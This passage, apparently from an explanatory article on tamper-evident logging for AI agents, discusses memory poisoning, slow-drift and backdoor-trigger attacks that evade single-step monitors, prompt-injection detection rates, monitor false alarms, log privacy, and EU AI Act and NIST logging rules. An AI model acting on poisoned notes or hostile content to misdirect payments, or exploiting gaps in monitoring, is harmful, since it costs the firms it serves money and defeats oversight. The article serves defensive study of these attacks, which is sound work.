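A structured log is also easier to search. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, a structured query about safety-check decisions returned only relevant events, while about one in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant. Their system also detected every edited, deleted or reordered event. This confirms that the hash chain works, but it doesn't show whether the system can detect poisoned memories.

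### Attacks that pass when each step is checked alone

An investigator can trace a payment one step at a time, but a monitor may have to compare several sessions to detect trouble in advance. The study of 2,614 simulated attacks mentioned earlier, by a researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary, supports this. They examined four types of attack, which they call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

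According to the researcher's article, reprinted by Stuff, the slow-drift and triggered attacks that got past single-step checks showed their effects only in later interactions. Some agents looked more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack developed. A monitor that cleared an agent after one quiet session could therefore miss the attack. The article gives no detection rates for the four attack types, so it doesn't show how many more attacks a review of the whole sequence would catch.

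*DriftNet* (2026) detects prompt injection within a run by labelling every step. It identified exactly the steps at which hostile content entered in 98.7% of attacked runs. It raised no alarm on 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an attack, and it flagged 2.9% of the deliberately difficult harmless runs. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of 12,536 labelled runs, explains that knowing the exact step helps the operator see what to undo and which source to distrust.

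These rates may not apply to the joinery firm's payment, because DriftNet looks for hostile content that arrives during a task, and the false number on day 45 came from the assistant's own notes.

### Privacy, volume and unread alerts

A log this detailed is worth stealing, since it could contain suppliers' emails, account numbers and the salary list. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping hashes in the log and the full text in an encrypted store. But an ordinary hash would not hide a UK account number, because the number has only eight digits and a thief could hash all 100 million possibilities and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

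Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can read only those three, unless someone forces the firm to hand over the key for a whole batch. *aiAuthZ* (2026) makes old private text unreadable after a set period but keeps its hash and the decision the system made. The firm would still know that note 7 came from an outside attachment. It couldn't read the logged copy, but if the email was still in the mailbox, the firm could check it against the hash.

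Storage is a problem mainly for large users. A run of a thousand records takes about half a megabyte, which is negligible for a joinery firm. Shah and Kathrotia calculate that a million such runs a day would add about half a terabyte daily, not counting the source texts. If the agent operates a web browser, screenshots can bring a single run to hundreds of megabytes or more.

More records can also produce more alerts than anyone will read. When researchers replayed existing agent logs through a rule-based monitor, it caught most attack sequences but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would get 293 false alarms, and a real alert could easily go unread. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the monitor's false alarms to logs that lacked approvals and times.

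Even a perfect trace can't recover the money after the transfer, but the program can follow the same links before it pays. If it had traced the account number through note 7 to the attachment, instead of trusting the name on the note, the payment policy would have held the transfer for a phone call.

### Legal duties and proposed standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 generally require companies that supply or use such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

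These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them until December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An assistant that only pays invoices probably isn't high-risk. Keeping logs for six months would cover the 74 days in the example, but the Act doesn't require logs to be kept as long as the memory itself. If a note misdirects a payment after seven months, the log showing where the note came from might already have been deleted.

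In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents. NIST proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and asks for comments on how organisations should record an agent's actions and link them to the person who authorised them. The paper imposes no duty to keep logs.
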